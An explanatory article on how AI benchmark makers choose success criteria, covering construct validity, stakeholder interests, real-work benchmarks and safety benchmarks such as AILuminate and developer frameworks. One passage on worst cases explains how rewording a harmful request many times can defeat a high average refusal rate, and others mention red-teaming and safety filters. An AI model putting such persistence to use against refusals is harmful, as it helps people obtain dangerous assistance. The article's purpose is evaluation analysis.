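# Choosing evaluation criteria for AI benchmarks: announced goals and stakeholder interests

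## What a benchmark is and who relies on its score

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or requests that a safe system should refuse. Every system gets the same tasks, and the result is usually a single number, such as 90%. That number depends on what the benchmark's makers choose to count as success. They may base this choice on a goal they have announced, such as measuring mathematical reasoning, or on the interests of the people who will buy, operate, use, regulate or be affected by the system. A system can do very well by one of these standards and poorly by the other.

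*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, adopts a definition under which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when researchers take them up as a "shared framework for the comparison of methods". Some tests of AI systems don't fit this definition. In red-teaming, for example, testers probe a system for weaknesses and can change their attack as they go. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, leaves such testing out of its best-practice guidance.

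### The parts of a benchmark

A hypothetical benchmark tests software that answers customers' emails. A university group collects 400 emails that customers sent to an online furniture shop. In 240 the customer asks about a delivery, in 120 they want a refund, and in 40 they report a dangerous defect, such as a cracked chair leg. The group announces that its benchmark measures the quality of customer service.

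The emails are the task set. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a scheme from Meta for documenting AI evaluations, lists the sources that tasks come from. Existing public datasets make it easy to compare a new system with earlier ones, but the system may have been trained on them. Experts can write hard, clean tasks, but this is expensive. Real usage data, like the shop's emails, are closest to the actual work, but they raise privacy problems, and one shop's emails may differ from another's. Because 60% of its emails are about deliveries, the group has already made delivery questions the largest part of "quality".

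A scoring rule turns each answer into points, and it usually needs a reference answer and a judge. The makers of a programming benchmark can run the code to see whether it works, but email replies can't be tested that way. Human experts could grade the replies, though Bordes and colleagues describe expert grading as slow, expensive and limited in scale. So the group has an experienced support agent write a reference reply to each email, and a language model compares the software's reply with it. The software earns one point if its reply offers the customer the same solution, and none otherwise.

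Aggregation turns the 400 separate marks into a score. Suppose the group tests two systems:

| | Delivery (240) | Refund (120) | Dangerous defect (40) | Share of all 400 | Mean of the three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 228 (95%) | 108 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 90% | 81.7% |
| System B | 216 (90%) | 102 (85%) | 38 (95%) | 89% | 90% |

If every email counts equally, System A wins by a point. If the group averages the three categories, so that 40 defect reports weigh as much as 240 delivery questions, the same marks put System B ahead by more than eight points. This is why Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object, in *Evaluation Cards*, to reports that give only a model, a benchmark's name and a score. They trace each score through as many as five levels, down to the split (a subcategory, like the defect emails) and the metric (the scoring rule). In one of their examples, GPT-5's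 reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, is its accuracy on the advanced-maths part of a version named MATH-500.

System A's four-email lead is weak evidence that it would also do better on next year's mail. If the 400 emails are a random sample of the shop's mail, the standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point lead. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has worked on better estimates of this uncertainty, using the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks.

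Some benchmarks also have a pass mark. If the group sets it at 85% of all emails, both systems pass. In *Key Evaluation Checklist*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (2004), one of the founders of evaluation as a discipline, called minimum standards "bars" and the weights given to each quality "stars". A bar can apply to a single quality as well as to the total. A shop that requires 90% on defect reports would reject System A, however well it does on parcel tracking.

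### Criterion, indicator and standard

Scriven's checklist comes from programme evaluation, the discipline that assesses public policies, schooling and social programmes. Evaluators have argued for decades about what it means to judge something good, and their literature already contains most of the vocabulary that benchmarks need, though not in very tidy form. In *What evaluation criteria are used in policy evaluation research*, Mavrot, Potluka and colleagues reviewed 179 publications from five policy fields. They noted that authors rarely define the word "criterion" precisely, but collected several definitions that fit together.

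The evaluator Jane Davidson defines criteria as the attributes we look at to see how good a thing is. In Scriven's stricter later definition, a criterion is part of the meaning of "a good X", so anyone explaining what a good X is would mention it. An indicator is a factor that evidence links to being a good X but that is not part of being one. Robert Stake added that a criterion becomes a basis for judgement or action only when someone sets a standard, the level that counts as good enough.

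In the furniture shop, giving the customer a correct solution is a criterion, because nobody could explain good customer service without it. Agreement with the agent's reference reply is an indicator, since a reply can differ from the reference and still solve the problem, or copy its wording and get the refund amount wrong. The 85% pass mark is a standard. Scriven admitted that many characteristics fall near the border between criteria and indicators. Speed, for example, is part of good service for a customer whose chair has just cracked, but perhaps only a sign of an efficient system for someone asking about opening hours.

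The meaning of "criterion" varies. Scriven's earlier *Evaluation Thesaurus* also used the word for indicators, and Daniel Stufflebeam, another founder of the field, defined criteria as standards. In work on AI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, borrow from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, and reserve "criterion" for anything directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. Scriven's stricter sense is more useful for asking whether a benchmark rewards the right things, because it separates the quality people care about from the evidence for it. A developer who trains software to imitate the agent's phrasing can raise the indicator without serving customers any better.

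### From the score to the announced goal

An announced goal is what a benchmark's makers publicly say it measures or is for. In the example, the goal is "the quality of customer service", an abstraction that nobody can observe directly in the way they can count correct replies. Psychometricians call such an abstraction a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

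Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between measurement, evaluation and claim. A measurement is a result, such as a system solving 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. An evaluation interprets that result in context, here as proficiency in competition algebra. A claim goes further, for instance to human-level mathematical reasoning. They compare two claims that someone might base on good Olympiad results. The first, that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, is a fairly small step because the problems use similar techniques. The second, that the system reasons as well as a human expert, is harder to support because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, and the Olympiad problems are poor evidence of those.

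System A's 360 correct replies are decent evidence that it can handle routine written enquiries to the shop. They are much weaker evidence about customer service in general, which includes telephone calls and disputes that run over ten messages. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a test that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one. That seems right, but it leaves the reader to judge whether the test supports the claim being made, since the score is the same whatever the claim.

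### Stakeholders and what they want

Even a perfectly valid test of the announced goal could leave out something that matters to stakeholders, meaning anyone who acts on a benchmark's result or bears the consequences of a system's use. Scriven noted that some evaluators reserve the word for people "upstream" of a programme, such as funders and political supporters, while others include everyone the programme affects. The wider sense suits AI better, because many of the people affected have no part in buying the system. The shop's stakeholders include its manager, the support staff, the customers and the child who sits on the cracked chair. Scriven also warned that the people a programme affects often do not know its name or goals, or even that it affected them. For example, a customer may never learn that software wrote the reply.

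A stakeholder's preferences, needs and interests can differ. A preference is what they say or show they want, a need is what they must have to reach their ends, and an interest is what in fact makes them better off. For example, a customer might write that her new chair wobbles and ask for a discount voucher. She prefers the voucher, but she wants to keep using the chair and needs a replacement leg to do so. Her interest includes not falling, and it may be best served by a reply that tells her to stop using the chair today, though she did not ask for that advice and may find it annoying. A benchmark that rewarded customer satisfaction ratings would probably favour a reply that offers the voucher.

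What people want, what they need and what benefits them often coincide. Someone who asks where a parcel is wants the answer, needs it and benefits from it. But evaluators have good reason to list them separately. Scriven's checklist puts the needs of the affected population in one entry and personal and organisational goals and desires in another. Mavrot and colleagues report that Davidson went further and treated the needs of those affected as the criteria for judging outcomes. On that view, an evaluator has to find out who is affected and what they need before deciding what to score.

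### The decisions that rest on a score

People use scores for two broad purposes. Formative evaluation helps makers improve something while they are still building it, and summative evaluation helps people decide whether to accept it. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat Stake's analogy, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative evaluation and the guests tasting it is summative. They insist that the difference lies in the purpose, so the same test can serve both. The developer can run the software on the 400 emails every week to find mistakes, and the shop can use the final score to decide whether to buy it.

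If a developer has spent months correcting an AI model's mistakes on a benchmark's emails, the final score may reflect practice on those emails more than skill with emails in general. Salaudeen and colleagues liken this to "teaching to the test". Benchmark makers can guard against it by keeping some tasks private, but outsiders then can't check those tasks.

Bordes and colleagues divide the uses of evaluations more finely, into development, selection, deployment and research. They group regulators with operators under deployment. The table lists regulation separately because an operator decides about its own use of one system, while a regulator sets a threshold that applies to every developer.

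| Decision | Who makes it | What they need from a benchmark | In the furniture-shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Researchers and engineers at the developer | Fast runs and detailed errors | The developer studies the 16 defect reports that System A got wrong |
| Selecting a model | Managers and procurement staff | Clear differences, on tasks like their own | The shop's manager chooses between A and B |
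| Deploying a model | Operators | Wide coverage of failures, above all rare and serious ones | The head of support decides whether replies may go out unchecked |
| Regulating models | Legislators and public agencies | A threshold they can apply to every developer | An agency decides whether software may handle defect reports at all |
| Research | The scientific community | Construct validity and results that others can reproduce | A linguist studies how well models follow complaints |

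Bordes and colleagues point out that these demands conflict, because a benchmark quick enough for engineers to run every week will probably be too small to catch the one reply in a thousand that worries an operator.

Most of these decision-makers did not build the benchmark, and many did not run it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. These users often have little to check a score against. Reuel and colleagues gathered more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. That second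 figure comes from the small minority of results with more than one source, so it may not hold for the rest.

Benchmarks are already part of how the European Union regulates AI. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the EU classes a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials are to assess with tools including "indicators and benchmarks". The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In Scriven's terms, this amount of computation is an indicator, because it tends to accompany capability but isn't part of it. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, proposes to identify these models more directly by reducing scores on a varied set of existing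 benchmarks to a simpler measure of capability.

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed in June 2026, instructs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to such models, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. As of October 2026, the government had not published the resulting framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

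A bank that wants software to find holes in its own defences will see a strong result on a hacking benchmark as a reason to buy, but under these laws the security agency will see the same result as a reason for scrutiny. Whether an AI system has done well therefore depends on whose criteria are used. The bank's customers also have a good deal to lose, yet the table of decisions does not include them. The evaluation theorist Tineke Abma, whom Mavrot and colleagues quote, warned that conventional evaluation lets certain criteria dominate and so excludes "other criteria, values, voices and people".

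## How capability benchmarks choose their criteria

A capability benchmark tests what an AI system can do. Its makers usually start by naming an ability, such as reasoning or coding. They then choose tasks that seem to require it and a metric to score the answers, and finally make a claim about what the scores show. Each step helps determine what counts as success, even if the makers never use the word "criterion".

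The announced goal of GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics word problems, is to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its metric is exact match, under which an answer earns a point only if it is identical to the reference answer. A model that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last subtraction therefore gets no credit, while one that has memorised the answer gets full credit.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K as an example and call it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are more doubtful that the score shows logical reasoning in general, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

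### A review of 445 benchmarks

GSM8K is the worked example in a much larger review. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then removed papers that did not fit, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded how the benchmark's makers had handled every step from defining the ability to making claims about it.

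| Step | What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Tasks | At least some tasks from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Tasks | At least some tasks from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Tasks | Random sampling, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Metric | Exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Metric | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
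| Claim | Evidence that the benchmark measures its target | 53.4% |
| Claim | A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |

The first figure is less encouraging than it looks, because nearly half of the definitions concern something contested, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks have a definition that most researchers would accept. The 16% for statistics is probably the most damaging result, because most of these papers would have reported System A's one-point lead in the furniture shop as a clear win.

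These shares are approximate. Agreement between two experts reading the same paper was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extent of reuse is also unclear, because the paper's recommendations give 38.2% for exams and earlier benchmarks together, less than the 42.6% given for earlier benchmarks alone. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

BetterBench (2024), an older and smaller project, had found similar weaknesses. Its team, led by Anka Reuel, who later worked on *Evaluation Cards*, checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most of the benchmarks neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate.

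### How makers pick tasks and metrics

Reusing an exam saves the work of writing questions, but the exam was designed for another purpose. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that pupils can work with on paper, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers, which are hard for language models. About one in eight benchmarks in their review took tasks solely from datasets that were easy to get. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

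Exact match is popular partly because a computer can apply it thousands of times at very little cost, but it needs a task with a single right answer. Programming allows a looser automatic check. SWE-bench gives a model reported faults in real software and runs tests on its repairs. In the furniture shop, a computer could check whether a reply gave the right refund amount, but it could not easily check whether the reply was kind. A benchmark maker who insisted on automatic marking would probably drop kindness from the criteria.

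Language models can now mark longer work against a checklist. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes BankerToolBench, a test of junior bankers' tasks. An AI judge agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other (84.6%). This suggests the marking is fairly reliable, but bankers still had to write the checklists, which average 150 items per task.

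Benchmark makers also choose tasks by how often current models fail them. If every leading model scores 98%, researchers can't tell which is better, and they call the benchmark saturated. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, explain how much expertise it takes to write a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. Choosing hard tasks is sensible for tracking progress at the frontier, but it leaves out the parts of the job that models do well, so the tasks are no longer a fair sample of the job. A company that wants to automate its routine invoices would learn more by testing models on those invoices.

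Realistic tasks are expensive to run. When the office-work benchmark AA-Briefcase launched in June 2026, the most capable model tested cost more than $31 per task, or roughly $2,800 to run all 91 tasks once. Human graders add to the cost, but testers who replace them with an AI judge may have to change the test. According to its *Benchmarking methodology* page, Mercor uses an AI judge for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that human experts originally graded, and omits seven tasks because they would require the AI to judge video or archive files.

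Researchers who want to compare results also have a reason to keep using a familiar test, and with it the old criteria, because a new test has no earlier scores. Kan and colleagues complain that GDPval still appears in major model announcements more than a year after its release, though its design predates capable agents (systems that carry out many steps with files and tools). Hsia, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, test agents on tasks devised by investment banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers. They turn off web search to keep the results reproducible, as TechInformed reports, though few analysts work without it.

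These habits leave much of the economy without a benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, matches 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations have at least one task with five or more benchmark questions, and the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 listed work tasks, or about 5%. Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. One likely reason is that a programmer produces files that a computer can test, while much of a nurse's or teacher's work happens in person.

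Mercor sells expert-written tasks, so it has an interest in finding gaps in benchmark coverage. AI companies hire it to improve their models, according to CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, and it publishes its own series of benchmarks. The counts could still be right, but they depend on which benchmarks Mercor chose to include.

### Four benchmarks of "real work"

Four recent benchmarks all announce real work as their target, yet recent high scores on them range from 86% down to 3%.

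Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built GDPval from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). According to the research group Epoch AI, they took the highest-earning occupations within each sector that people do mainly on computers. Professionals from these 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Wages and GDP are a reasonable guide to commercial value, but they indicate little about whose needs are most urgent.

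The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index (RLI), according to Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025). They collected finished projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page reports that 240 of 550 projects passed checks for completeness and quality. The median project took a human 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. They excluded projects that need direct contact with the client, so the benchmark gives a model no credit for asking a good question about an unclear brief.

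Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test the company developed with experts from firms including Google and McKinsey. Its tasks belong to four projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Their files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the files contradict each other.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, disagrees with OpenAI about which work matters. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few high-return sectors, and call it a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP. Their test, GDPx, covers 11 domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen partners supplied the 206 tasks, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard.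 Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes the partners as start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. This gives them some commercial reason to show what models still can't do.

The table compares the four. The GDPval score comes from a leaderboard that Mercor runs, and the RLI score comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some details of GDPx come from Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* and menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*.

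| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as success | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A prompt with all the necessary details, plus reference files | Experts, who don't know which is which, compare the work with a human professional's | 86.0% (Grok 4.6, with Mercor's AI judge) |
| RLI | The client's brief and the project files | Human graders find the work at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
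| GDPx | A simulated workplace and, by default, up to eight hours | A pass or a partial mark, depending on the domain; the score averages three attempts and weights all domains equally | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| AA-Briefcase | Hundreds of files per task, including emails, chats and documents | The work passes every check on the task's list | 3% of tasks (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

The last row uses AA-Briefcase's strictest measure. Artificial Analysis ranks models by a combined Elo score, a rating like those used in chess, which also reflects how each model's analysis and presentation compare with other models'.

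These scores come from different models, but a single model's results vary almost as much across benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% on GDPval's public tasks in Mercor's run but passed every check on only 3% of AA-Briefcase's tasks.

### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the RLI both compare a model's work with a professional's, so the definition of success explains little of the gap between their scores. In autumn 2025, experts rated the best models' work as equal or better on about half of GDPval's public tasks, while the best agent did as well on 2.5% of RLI projects. The kind of work probably accounts for most of this difference. RLI projects can require video, audio, 3D models and engineering drawings, whereas GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The top RLI score was 4% in February 2026, according to Epoch AI, and 41.3% nine months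 later, so the gap also reflected which skills models had acquired by 2025.

GDPval's graders may also have rewarded layout and visual design, which OpenAI did not announce as criteria. The Decoder suspects this in *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), because Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. The explanation seems plausible, though the tasks in each format may also differ in difficulty. AA-Briefcase marks presentation separately from analysis, so readers can at least see when a well-presented report is wrong.

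Some of GDPval's high scores may reflect preparation for its tasks, since OpenAI has published 220 of them and developers can practise on them. When Mercor extended the benchmark with its own tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 61.8%, down from 86.0% on the public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored 62.9%, down from 85.6%. The added tasks may instead be harder. Artificial Analysis keeps all of AA-Briefcase's scored tasks private, and the RLI has only 10 public projects, which don't count toward its scores.

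A GDPval prompt contains the facts the model needs, but at work, finding those facts is often much of the job. Artificial Analysis identified which files a model must read to pass each check. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Having to find the facts therefore lowers scores, but by far too little to explain a fall from 86% to 3%.

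The rule that a model must pass every check to complete a task has a much larger effect. Suppose a task has 20 checks and a model has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Mistakes in real work tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be higher, but a model can still get most things right and complete few tasks. Whether the strict rule is fair depends on who receives the work. A manager who checks the report anyway may be happy with 18 correct items out of 20, while a client who receives it unchecked may lose money because of the two errors.

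BankerToolBench shows how the success rate for a single set of outputs depends on the standard applied. The bankers judged none of the outputs ready to send to a client. They thought 13% needed light edits, 19% needed moderate changes, 41% needed a major rework and 27% were unusable. The success rate is therefore 0%, 13%, 32% or 73%, depending on how much editing a bank will accept.

The low scores on GDPx are due more to its difficulty, which its makers intended. Almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law, but those zeros account for only a small part of the low scores, because the other nine domains are hard too. Without finance and law, Claude Opus 5.5's average would rise from 12.0% to 14.7%.

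Models look more capable on a different test of financial work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor paid 12 junior accountants to attempt simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average and usually took between 30 minutes and three hours per attempt. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. In GDPx's finance case, a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. An accounting firm could reasonably conclude that models are ready for simplified, well-defined tasks but not for work like the GDPx case.

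Barton's experiment also shows why a human comparison matters. If a model scored 40% on those tasks, a reader who hadn't seen the accountants' results would probably think it was incompetent.

### The test setup as a criterion

To do any of this work, a model needs other software, often called a harness, which controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. Bean and colleagues recommend making such tools part of the benchmark, because otherwise scores will vary with each tester's setup. They found a small example of this problem in GSM8K, whose makers gave their own model a calculator.

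The problem is much bigger in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that test how well a system can work out unfamiliar rules without instructions. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

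The standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, which suits researchers who want to compare models. It also tests how well each model copes with generic software. The adapted setup shows what a model can achieve with good support, which may matter more to a customer, provided the product they buy includes the same support.

A change of harness can also reverse a ranking. ShellBench tests agents on everyday chores involving emails, calendars and bills. In UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 when both run in a program called Pi, but loses when both run in Anthropic's Claude Code. For GDPx, SemiAnalysis ran each model in its maker's software where possible, so the ranking partly compares that software.

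Safety filters are also part of the setup. Kan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have filters that block requests that look dangerous, and that these lowered the models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when those three domains are excluded.

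## How safety benchmarks choose their criteria

A safety benchmark tests whether an AI system avoids causing harm, or whether it has abilities that someone could use to cause harm. The filters that lower a model's GDPx score would raise its score on most safety benchmarks. GDPval could start from jobs that people already do, but safety benchmarks start from events that should not happen, and someone has to decide which events to include. The choice usually comes from a published list of hazards, a threshold in a developer's own safety framework, or a law.

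Most safety benchmarks are recent. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey in which roughly 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023 alone.

### Hazard lists

MLCommons, an industry consortium whose founders include Google and Microsoft, released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. Shaona Ghosh, Heather Frase and colleagues (2025) list its 12 hazard categories in *AILuminate*. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health, for example), depend on context, because a reply that is unsuitable for a general chatbot may be fine in a product for doctors.

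Testers send the system 12,000 hidden prompts, and MLCommons offers developers a similar set for practice. A group of language models then marks whether each reply violates a written standard. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which is that fewer than 0.1% of replies violate the standard. The lower grades compare the system with a reference system based on small models that anyone can download. A system is "Very Good" if its violation rate is less than half the reference's, and "Poor" if its rate is more than three times the reference's. If the reference violates the standard on 2% of prompts, for example, a system at 0.8% would be "Very Good" and one at 7% would be "Poor". "Good" means roughly as safe as some small models were when MLCommons set the reference.

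An MLCommons working group chose the categories through an open process that included people from companies, universities and civil society. Large companies can pay for the time this takes more easily than charities can. Many of the people at risk don't use the system themselves. For example, someone's ex-partner might ask a chatbot to find their new address. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's first version tests only single messages, so it can't detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

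The choice of grader can matter as much as the list of criteria. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on an automated service called Perspective API to detect hateful and toxic language. Researchers have adopted the service's scores as the standard for toxicity despite its known biases, and the service will soon close. A good result on this benchmark means that a model avoided text the service rates as toxic, which is an indicator of harmlessness, but probably a weaker one for groups whose ordinary speech the service misjudges.

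### Averages and worst cases

If 5% of replies about deliveries are wrong, the furniture shop's manager can plan for staff to correct them. An average error rate is much less useful when a single failure can do serious harm, because thousands of good answers don't make up for that harm.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found this difference between whole research communities. Benchmark makers typically want to compare systems, so they report aggregates such as mean accuracy. Safety evaluators often look for extreme cases because they want assurance that harmful behaviour stays within some limit.

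If a chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with making a poison, someone who words the request in 100 different ways has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A chatbot can therefore have a high average refusal rate even though a persistent user will probably get an answer.

Rare failures are also hard to find. AILuminate has an average of 1,000 hidden prompts per category. If a system passes all 1,000, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, by the "rule of three" (three divided by the number of trials gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A service that receives a million such requests a month could then give about 3,000 harmful replies. Safety testers add red-teaming partly because it can find failures that a fixed list misses. Red-teaming results are harder to compare across systems, since each system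 faces a different attack.

When testers measure a dangerous ability, such as hacking, they give the model good tools and many attempts, because its best performance is the worst case for the public. A lower score can count as an improvement, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, presented the reduced hacking score of its Kimi K3.1 Pro as one.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, a model reached the "High" threshold in biology if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then had to have safeguards in place before releasing the model. The threshold is qualitative, so staff have to judge which test results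 amount to "meaningful help".

The developer chooses which abilities to test, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may consult outside testers, usually on terms it has agreed to. The developer loses revenue if it declares too early that a model has crossed a threshold, but much of the harm from a late declaration falls on people who had no part in the decision.

A recent case at Anthropic shows how much room for judgement remains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed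 to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

That conclusion may be right, but METR and the framework measured progress differently. In the framework's 2025 version, the threshold meant making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The framework measured progress by training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. METR used a later baseline and an index of capabilities, so its doubling may not be equivalent to the framework's. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, so outsiders have less evidence for judging the conclusion.

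### Legal duties

Legislators can take some of these choices away from developers. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, list several places where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks. Benchmarks help identify the most capable general-purpose models, and they are expected to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

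Burden and colleagues note that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" in two senses. Article 51 concerns measuring a model's capabilities, while Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them to find and reduce that risk. A regulator could satisfy Article 51 with a broad set of ordinary capability benchmarks, but these would provide little evidence of whether a model's safeguards work.

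The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting roughly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. A company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Each company proposes its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable. The risks fall on the public, including people outside Europe whom nobody consulted.

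Lawmakers also have to decide which models a law covers, and a convenient indicator can go out of date quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Since June, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25, which the EU already uses. That would help for a while, but if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually be able to train equally capable models below the new threshold too.

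### What developers and outsiders report

The code's four risks mostly concern catastrophes. AI systems also affect people in more ordinary ways, through biased answers, leaked personal data, energy use and the working conditions of data labelers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how often anyone reports on these effects.

The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, most of them studies or leaderboards by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics, giving 0 if the topic was missing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. They also interviewed ten representatives of model developers. The study left out joint evaluations with bodies like METR, which mostly concern other risks,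 such as biological weapons.

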